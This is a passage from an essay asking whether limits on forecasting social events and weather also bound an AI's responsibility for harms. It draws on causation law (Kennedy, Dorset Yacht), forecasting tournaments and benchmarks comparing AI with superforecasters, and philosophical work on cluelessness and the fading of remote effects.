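MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability also contributed. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and outsiders could not know that it would commit 10,000 agents to the problem. Alpöge and a colleague were working on a rival proof, so each side had reason to keep its progress secret. Chance could also have changed the order of events. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Most forecasters did not know these things, but someone inside the companies would have known some of them.

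### Whether an AI that makes discoveries escapes Popper

Popper's argument about predicting one's own future knowledge also applies to an AI that makes discoveries. If it could say exactly what it will discover next month, it would already have discovered it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither could have used that suggestion before one of them thought of it.

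But the argument only rules out predicting one's own discoveries, so one mind could still predict another's. A teacher who knows a theorem can predict that a bright pupil will soon work it out, and can describe the likely proof. Similarly, an AI that had already found a result could foresee that human researchers would reach it, and could think through what they might do with it. Much of what Popper considered unknowable to society might then be knowable to the AI. Publishing the result would change when people learned it, but the AI could take that into account.

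Discoveries that no one has made yet could still make the AI's forecasts wrong. Faster research could even reduce how far ahead it can forecast, because more unforeseen inventions would arrive each year. The AI might foresee a kind of harm without knowing which invention would cause it. For example, a laboratory that runs thousands of agents on problems in biology can't predict what they will find, but it can recognise that some of the findings may be dangerous.

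### When a free act breaks the chain

None of these arguments shows that a free choice makes later events impossible to foresee. The second claim does not depend on choices being unpredictable. Its classic statement is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that when one person creates a situation and a second person commits a free, deliberate and informed act intended to exploit it, that act normally breaks the causal chain between the first person and the harm.

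In one of their examples, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze then spreads the flames to a forest, A caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and B, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, B caused the forest fire and A did not. In both cases, the forest would not have burned without A's cigarette.

"Free" has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about free will. In Hart and Honoré's sense, an act is not free if, for example, the person acts under threat or is too young to understand it. It doesn't matter whether earlier events determined the act. A court can therefore apply the principle without deciding between libertarians and compatibilists. For the same reason, a reliable forecast of B's act would not make it less free.

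The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the more predictable a human act is, the less willing people are to treat it as breaking the causal chain. If A had known that B visited the bracken every day with a can of petrol, few people would let A off so easily. English courts have taken both approaches.

### *Kennedy* and *Dorset Yacht*

In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man's free choice to inject himself with heroin broke the causal chain, even though the choice was unsurprising. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) describes evidence that the man asked Simon Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself, returned the syringe and soon afterwards stopped breathing. Kennedy could hardly have doubted that the man would use the heroin, and the warning suggests Kennedy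 knew it might be fatal.

A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter for supplying a drug that killed its user, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the conviction. The Lords ruled that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely injects the drug and dies. According to LawTeacher's *R v Kennedy*, they reasoned that criminal law must respect free will and treat an adult of sound mind as autonomous. They did not ask how likely the injection was. Lord Bingham quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who had written that urging someone to act may make the act much more likely without causing it.

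The House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for training. The officers had orders to keep them under control, but went to bed. Seven of the offenders escaped at night, boarded a yacht and collided with another. The second yacht's owners sued the government. The Lords had to decide before any trial whether the officers could have owed the owners a duty of care, so they assumed that the owners' allegations were true. The owners alleged that five of the seven had escaped before, and that the officers knew or should have known that they would probably try again and take a boat.

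The government argued that nobody is liable for a wrong done by another adult who is not their servant or acting for them. Lord Reid replied that the officers would be liable for their own carelessness, because they should have seen where it was likely to lead. He held that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "something very likely to happen", and that a foreseeable possibility is not enough. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, he noted, but nobody would call winning the natural and probable result. If the later act was likely, it did not matter that it was a crime.

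Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, calls it startling that this test replaces foreseeability with likelihood, and points out that Lord Reid relied on only two of the many cases about intervening acts. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's workmen had broken a water main and damaged a house, which then stood empty until squatters moved in and did nearly £30,000 of further damage. The judge who first heard the claim applied Lord Reid's test and found the squatters' damage too remote. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result, but Lord Denning rejected the test and treated the question as one of policy.

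*Kennedy* and *Dorset Yacht* are consistent because they differ in ways unrelated to predictability. *Kennedy* was about punishment, while *Dorset Yacht* was about compensation. The man who took the heroin chose to risk his own life, but the yacht's owners had not chosen to take any risk. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* also had custody of the offenders who did the damage and orders to control them. Lord Reid added that someone who merely happens to be near a person in distress has no legal duty to help. A passer-by who saw the escape would therefore probably not have been liable, even if she had been more certain than the officers of what the offenders would do.

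Under Lord Reid's test, an AI with enough foresight to tell which possible acts were very likely would lose the excuse, which people often have, that it could not tell. Greater foresight would make no difference under the rule in *Kennedy*, even if the AI were certain what the other person would choose. That rule rests on a normative judgment about whose act the harm is, so it would apply in the same way however far ahead human choices could be predicted.

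## How well people and AI forecast social events

Under Lord Reid's test, an AI's responsibility for what other people do depends on how well it can tell which of their acts are likely. No theorem gives a figure for this ability, but researchers have recorded and checked social forecasts for decades. If accuracy has a limit, their results might show where it is.

### Hit songs and viral posts

In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate groups, called worlds, and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

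A forecaster who knew only the songs would have to make the same forecast for all eight worlds, and so could not avoid errors where the worlds differed. Salganik and colleagues measured these differences as the average gap between a song's market shares in two worlds. The gap was larger when people could see the download counts than when they chose alone, and larger still when the website listed songs by popularity. "Lockdown", by the band 52 Metro, came 26th among people who chose alone, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

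This ceiling applies only to a forecaster who knows nothing about the visitors. Someone who knew the tastes and arrival order of the first few hundred people in each world could have done better. Later work suggests that the effect of early luck fades. In 2008 Salganik and Watts showed new visitors an inverted popularity ranking. Most songs kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the best ones gradually recovered. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed experiments of this kind in 2019 and argued that such mistakes usually correct themselves. A song's early popularity may therefore be harder to predict than its eventual popularity.

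Martin, Hofman and colleagues looked for a similar ceiling on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016). They tried to predict how far a link would spread before anyone had reposted it. If S is the final size of the cascade of reposts and X is everything the forecaster knows beforehand, the largest share of the variation in S that any forecast can explain is

R² = 1 − E[Var(S | X)] / Var(S).

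Var(S) is the variance among all cascades, and E[Var(S | X)] is the average variance among cascades that look identical to the forecaster. The best model explained less than half of the variance, even with an enormous amount of data about users, content and past performance. The most useful predictor was how far the same person's earlier posts had spread.

To see whether better data would help, they simulated cascades on an artificial network resembling Twitter, where they could know everything about each post. Much better predictions were possible if all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. A small error in estimating contagiousness, or slight differences between posts, made even the best possible predictions much less accurate. Small errors matter because, if each post leads to m further posts on average and m is below 1, the expected size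 of the whole cascade is 1/(1 − m). The expected size is 10 posts when m is 0.90 and 20 when it is 0.95, so misjudging m by about 5% can put the forecast out by a factor of two.

A cascade is easier to predict once it has begun. *Can cascades be predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) used the first few reshares of photos on Facebook to predict whether each cascade would double in size. The predictions were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI can likewise predict the effects of its actions better if it keeps watching them after it acts.

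### Six outcomes at age 15

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran a larger test of predicting life outcomes, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. The data came from a long-running American study of children born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. For half the families, the teams also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. The teams then predicted outcomes that the organisers had withheld.

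The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as complicated methods that could draw on thousands more. Three of the four variables described the mother (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine.

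These results do not establish a ceiling on prediction, even though many teams tried many methods, because all of them learned from the same 2,100 or so families. That is a small sample for finding patterns among 13,000 variables. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) distinguish irreducible error, which would remain even if a model made the best possible use of the variables, from learning error, which arises because the model has seen too few cases to find that best use. Data on more families would reduce the learning error. The researchers also interviewed 40 of the families and found important events and relationships that the surveys had missed, so better survey questions would reduce the error that had looked irreducible.

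A study with far more data did better, though on different outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model on Danish government records of jobs, incomes and medical visits, which cover the whole population of about six million. It predicted which middle-aged people would die within four years much more accurately than earlier models. Nobody has tried to predict the Fragile Families outcomes with data on that scale, so the low accuracy in that study mainly shows how well surveys of a few thousand families can predict them.

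### How accuracy falls with time

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political and economic experts in the 1980s, and by 2005 he had tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 of them. Harford writes that the experts were barely more accurate than random guessing. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat most of them. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner add that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

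Between 2011 and 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and each year named the best 2% superforecasters. Most questions covered less than a year. Everyone was less accurate at longer lead times, but superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers looking 100 days ahead. How far ahead people could usefully forecast these questions therefore depended heavily on who was forecasting, and the experts studied earlier had not been close to any limit.

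Some political questions remain partly predictable for decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

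The difference between topics makes sense, because a nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that outsiders can often detect, while a border may change after a sudden political collapse. Still, both kinds of event are rare, so the 25-year results are based on only a few cases.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are what FRI calls dataset questions, which a program generates from data series. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30 days than in an average month of the previous year. The other half, called market questions, come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and include whether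 a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

The main score is the Brier index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. This table shows the figures Harford gave in October 2026 and adds the equivalent Brier scores in the last column.

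| Forecaster | Brier index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| General-purpose AI model without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The superforecasters' index of 68.9 is the score of someone who gives a probability of 68.9% to every event that happens and 31.1% to every event that doesn't. It is not the share of their forecasts that were right. By this measure, the best people and machines are closer to 50, the score for giving every event a 50% chance, than to 100, the score for perfect foresight.

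According to Kučinskas and colleagues, the best AI score rose by 2.4 points in the year to October 2025, and a linear trend projected parity with superforecasters in May 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported likely parity about ten months ahead of that projection. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. A test for a difference between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite compatible with equal skill. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions alone.

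### Old baselines and copied prices

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) adds that the 2024 group worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the comparison. But the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals, so the benchmark probably understates what the best people can do.

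The adjustment also makes the index drift over time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the calculation for market questions. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market's prices scored 0.100, which gave the superforecasters a lead of 0.017. FRI subtracts that lead from the market's average error on all of the benchmark's market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026, and converts the result of about 0.060 into an index of 75.6. In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. It fell because later questions proved harder for the market. An index near 69 for both sides is therefore useful for comparing them on one date, but it doesn't represent a fixed level of accuracy.

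A more serious complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. In ForecastBench, forecasters on market questions usually see a recent market price, which already combines the judgment of many people. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have earned an index of 70.9 on market questions in August. About three-quarters of leaderboard entries scored no higher. FRI's own basic models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the latter is hardly better than always answering 50%.

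The two strongest entries do seem to improve on copying the market. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copier, and Cassi scored 5.7 points above it. None of the 527 entries beat the market convincingly after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. Tested alone, Cassi's lead over the market has a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' lead has a p-value of 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them alone because others had singled them out beforehand. That reason is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI had singled it out for its position on this same leaderboard.

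Trading profits are a different kind of evidence, because nobody can make money in a market by agreeing with its prices. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of one forecasting company that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. The founder did not expect to repeat this, since the AI had already made most of the easy profits. An AI that finds mispriced bets faster than people can is useful, but its profits may come more from neglected markets than from predicting events further ahead.

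### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner comparison in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, into another.

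For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. If the professionals gave that outcome 70%, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
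| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the professionals and the bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The tournament is too small to prove them equal. In spring, the plausible range for the difference ran from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots.

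Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, the bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Metaculus also runs a public contest, the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026 people took the top two places, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July forecasters on the site gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called Laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human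 forecasters. He still regards the Cup as more of an exhibition than a strict test. Entrants answer different numbers of questions, and those who answer more have more chances to score. In the spring Cup, for example, a bot running one of Anthropic's general models came 33rd among 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

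In November, Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal the best humans than that they beat them.

### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think there are few real tasks in which human limitations are severe enough for AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other tasks, chance keeps error from falling below a high limit, and they believe that "human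 performance is essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion.

If they are right, the second premise of the worry about responsibility is false for many kinds of social events. An AI would predict elections and wars about as well as a good team of people, however intelligent it became.

Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is a good test case. He generally disagrees with them but admits he has never found a decisive refutation of this claim. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about that level. If it keeps improving at its recent rate, it should be well ahead of them by mid-2027. He expected the answer to be fairly clear by July 2027 and decisive by July 2028.

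So far, the results fit both views. The bots cut their deficit against the professionals from 20 points to about one in less than a year. The deficit then barely changed, as it would if they had reached a ceiling. But Wilson found that the change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, and one season is a short time for judging whether progress has stopped.

Alexander's test is also easier to interpret if the bots win. A clear and lasting lead over teams of professionals on political questions would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A tie wouldn't necessarily support their view, because the human forecasters are improving too. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI for research, so a future tie might be between AI and people who rely on AI.

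Some evidence suggests that election forecasts can still improve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' probabilities for 16 Senate races, on the day before the US elections of November 2026, with prices on Polymarket, a large betting exchange. The superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.086 against the market's 0.101, assuming the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. So a market with a lot of money at stake had not reached the limit of prediction, although 16 races on one night amount to much less than 16 independent tests, since polling errors tend to run in the same direction.

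### Why parity does not show a ceiling

Equal scores for people and AI could mean that both have reached a limit, or that AI is improving and has just caught up with people, whose accuracy has stayed flat. The scores alone cannot show which is true. Suppose that every question in a tournament concerned an event with a true chance of 10.9%. A forecaster who knew this could do no better than a Brier score of 0.109 × 0.891, or 0.097, which is about where superforecasters and the best AI now stand. But forecasters who lacked some of the relevant facts could get the same score on events that were completely settled in advance, for which the lowest possible score is zero.

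Forecasting scores also depend on the choice of questions. In a sample of 200 ForecastBench market questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), only 12% of the events happened. A forecaster who knew only that figure could have answered 12% every time and had a Brier score of 0.106, so a good score on such questions largely reflects how rarely the events happen.

Disagreement between equally good forecasters is a better sign that there is room to improve. If two forecasters give probabilities p and q, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

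((p + q)/2 − o)² = ½(p − o)² + ½(q − o)² − ¼(p − q)².

The Brier score of two forecasters' average forecast is the average of their Brier scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. If both have Brier scores of 0.097 and typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts gives 0.087. Because the average is more accurate than either forecaster, neither had reached the limit that their combined information allows. In the spring tournament, professionals did better than bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams were clearly making different mistakes.

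Some of AI forecasters' mistakes also look fixable. De Neufville reports that they cannot read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident. Their great advantage is how much work they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville thinks an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

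Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal make a more general point in *On the unknowable limits to prediction* (2025). Irreducible error is relative to an information set, meaning whatever the forecaster has to go on. If Y is the outcome, X is the present information and Z is something extra, then

E[Var(Y | X, Z)] ≤ E[Var(Y | X)].

Extra information never increases the average uncertainty of a forecaster who uses it properly, and often reduces it. If 13,000 survey answers fail to predict part of a child's grades, that part may depend on something the survey left out, such as a neighbour who helps with homework, which another survey could ask about. Yan and Rahal therefore warn against calling something unpredictable just because current data do not predict it.

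No forecasting record, however long, can therefore prove an absolute limit, because it shows only that forecasters can do at least this well. Showing that nobody could do better requires an argument about how the events come about, such as the argument that errors in small eddies must spread to large ones. Nobody has an argument that strong for elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is best read as a prediction about the information forecasters will realistically have, and read that way, it could well hold for years.

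An AI company may also have information that tournament forecasters, who mostly work from public sources, do not. A system that talks to hundreds of millions of people could in principle learn what many of them intend to do, and might then predict their behaviour further ahead than any public forecasting record suggests.

### Long-range, conditional and causal forecasts

Nearly all the evidence on AI forecasting concerns events a few days to a few months away. In the ForecastBench sample just mentioned, the market questions had horizons of one week to five months, and the dataset questions had horizons of 7, 30 or 90 days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether good results on short-range, precisely worded questions carry over to long-range and vaguer ones. Forecasts of AI's own progress give reason for caution,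 since both human and AI superforecasters badly underestimated how soon a Millennium Prize problem would be solved.

Overall results from a large sample can hide biases in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with lead times from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecast probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

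For forecasts about events decades away, agreement between forecasters is often the only available check. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on the wording. This agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because all three may have relied on the same published evidence and shared a tendency to favor the status quo.

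Responsibility depends on causal forecasts, which compare the effects of different acts, but forecasting tournaments rarely include them. The closest they come is a plain conditional question, such as how likely a recession is if the opposition wins the next election. Even a correct answer can mislead readers about whether an opposition win would make a recession more likely.

Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of staying weak, and a strong one has a 20% chance of turning weak. The correct conditional forecast is then a 60% chance of a weak economy after an opposition win and a 30% chance after a government win. The winner has no effect on the economy in this example, but a voter who saw the forecast might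 conclude that the opposition is bad for it.

Alexander reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around the end of 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The systems did not seem to fully understand the questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect it to improve gradually. They were preparing a new test, with results due within months.

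One way to get from conditional to causal forecasts is to ask for a separate forecast under each combination of background conditions. In the example, comparing the two parties within a weak economy, and then within a strong one, would show no difference between them. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask a person to forecast, but an AI can do it easily. At least one company already does something like this. The method fails if it omits a condition that affects both the choice and the outcome, and a forecaster may not know that one is missing.

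Causal forecasts are harder to check than to make, because only one of the options ever happens. FRI's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer game modelled on *Civilization*. They can save a game, change a single decision and play on many times from the same point. They can then score an AI's forecast against the range of outcomes with and without the decision. Because a game is much simpler than a society, the method is better suited to showing how far accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions than how accurate an AI would be about real decisions.

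GPT-4 successfully predicted causal effects on real people in the survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues used, which is somewhat encouraging. But those experiments measured what people answered shortly after reading a short text. The worry about responsibility concerns effects that pass through many people over years, and nobody has yet scored an AI on forecasts of that kind. A good record at predicting whether a war will begin by March is only weak evidence that an AI could tell whether its own advice would make a war more likely.

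## Whether a limit on prediction is a limit on responsibility

Suppose that the weather has a firm prediction horizon, and that elections and wars have one too. This would bound an AI's responsibility only if responsibility ends where prediction does. The full reply to the worry therefore needs four premises:

1. An agent answers only for harms that it could foresee.
2. Past the prediction horizon, nobody can trace a particular harm in advance to a particular act.
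3. Most of the harms that made the worry seem unbounded lie past the horizon.
4. The horizon stays where it is however able the agent becomes.

If all four are true, there is a limit to the harms an AI is responsible for, and making the AI more capable does not change that limit.

### Liability without foresight

Strict liability seems to conflict with the first premise. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless and did not know about the shafts. The House of Lords still made him pay, because people who collect something dangerous on their land keep it at their own risk. But in *Cambridge Water* (1994), the Lords held that this rule covers only foreseeable kinds of damage. A tannery therefore did not have to pay when spilled solvent reached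 a drinking-water borehole more than a mile away, because nobody could have foreseen this at the time of the spills.

A legislature could go further and make AI companies pay even for harms of a kind that nobody could foresee. That would settle who bears the loss, but the worry is mainly about what an AI should weigh before it acts. Such a law would not help an AI choose between two acts, because the AI could not know which one would lead to the harm.

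The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised the related problem of moral luck in the 1970s. Two drivers neglect their brakes, and one gets home safely while the other kills a child who is in the road. Most people blame the second driver more, although neither could have known that a child would be there. But both could foresee that bad brakes might kill someone, so luck only decided which driver's risk came true. Few people call a driver a wrongdoer if the brakes fail without any neglect. The first premise therefore holds for fault, as long as foreseeing a harm means recognising the risk of it.

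The philosopher James Lenman holds that people can ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious human being could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reply that no fixed probability can separate these effects from the ones people must consider. Suppose that people may ignore any harm with a chance below 1 in 10,000. Someone is about to press a button that brings a modest benefit and has slightly less than that chance of killing one person. She then learns that the button has the same chance of killing a million people instead of one. Expected deaths have risen from about 0.0001 to about 100, so she should clearly reconsider, but the rule lets her ignore both risks.

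A better test is whether the act changes the odds. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), counts an effect as foreseeable for purposes of choice if the agent has clear reason to think it more likely after one act than after another, even if it is very unlikely either way. By this test the button's risk is foreseeable whatever its size, and the Hand formula can help decide whether it is worth avoiding. The test also drops Lenman's reference to human beings, so an AI that can tell how its acts change the odds is responsible for more than a person who can't.

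### Large effects that nobody can trace

Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, observed that what someone does today may change the universe forever, yet nobody guides a choice by a forecast that reaches more than a few centuries ahead. Anyone who calls an act even probably right therefore assumes that its later effects will not generally reverse the balance of good in the foreseeable future. Moore suggested that this might be true because an act's effects eventually become "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He admitted that he had not proved it, and thought that without a proof nobody has rational grounds for preferring one act to another.

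Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, compared the remote effects of an action to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which soon approach zero. Judge Andrews had used the same image in *Palsgraf* to make the opposite point. Smart thought it plausible that remote effects fade this way, but did not know how to prove it. He made an exception for Adam and Eve's decision whether to have a child, because the choice is between the end of the human race and an endless line of descendants. Ordinary parents need not worry about this, he thought, because if they have no distant descendants, other people will probably have more.

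In 2000, Lenman attacked the image of fading ripples with an example that Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman called Angie, who is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had not spared her, Hitler would never have existed.

Much smaller acts also change who exists later. As Greaves explains, someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays them both by a few seconds, and they then slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child does is partly a result of the good deed. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, a typical American motorist has three or four accidents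 in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. On those figures, about one in a hundred of the motorists who exist because of somebody's trip to the supermarket will be in a fatal accident. The motorists who would otherwise have existed would have had accidents too.

Chaos changes the weather in the same way, but within weeks. Suppose that an act shifts the state of a chaotic system by an amount a, and that a forecaster's measurement error is e. By the horizon formula, the act's effect becomes as large as the system allows after a time (1/λ) ln(Δ/a), while the forecaster loses track of the system after (1/λ) ln(Δ/e). The forecaster can foresee a full-sized effect of the act only between those two times, a period of

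(1/λ) ln(Δ/e) − (1/λ) ln(Δ/a) = (1/λ) ln(a/e).

If errors double every two days and the act is a thousand times larger than the measurement error, this period lasts about 20 days. If the act is smaller than the error, there is no such period. A single spoken remark disturbs the air by much less than the error in weather data, so nobody can predict how it will change the world's weather, although it eventually will.

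In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, which is why a small act can have vast effects and also why no one can foresee most of them.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos a distraction in this debate. They point out that systems can be sensitive to small changes without being chaotic, and that chaotic systems keep to a stable overall pattern. They are right that their argument needs only the facts about conception, but chaos helps explain why better instruments would not let an AI follow most of these effects. The second premise is true for acts as small as a remark.

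### When unknown effects cancel

If an act's unforeseeable effects are much larger than its foreseeable ones, weighing the foreseeable ones may seem pointless. Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lays out the steps. If the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total, a consequentialist can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. But he clearly did, so on this argument consequentialism must be false.

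Greaves shows that the unseen effects of an act almost never cancel out. Suppose that an act is certain to save one life and also has a million remote effects, each independently as likely to save a life as to end one. The remote effects add up to a net gain or loss of about 800 lives on average. The chance that they balance exactly is less than 1 in 1,000, so the act turns out better than doing nothing only about 50.04% of the time.

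The remote effects do cancel in expectation. Before anyone knows how they will turn out, their possible totals average to zero, so the act's expected value is the one life it certainly saves, and it is still worth doing. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly argues that even high stakes don't change ordinary judgments of expected value if nobody can foresee them.

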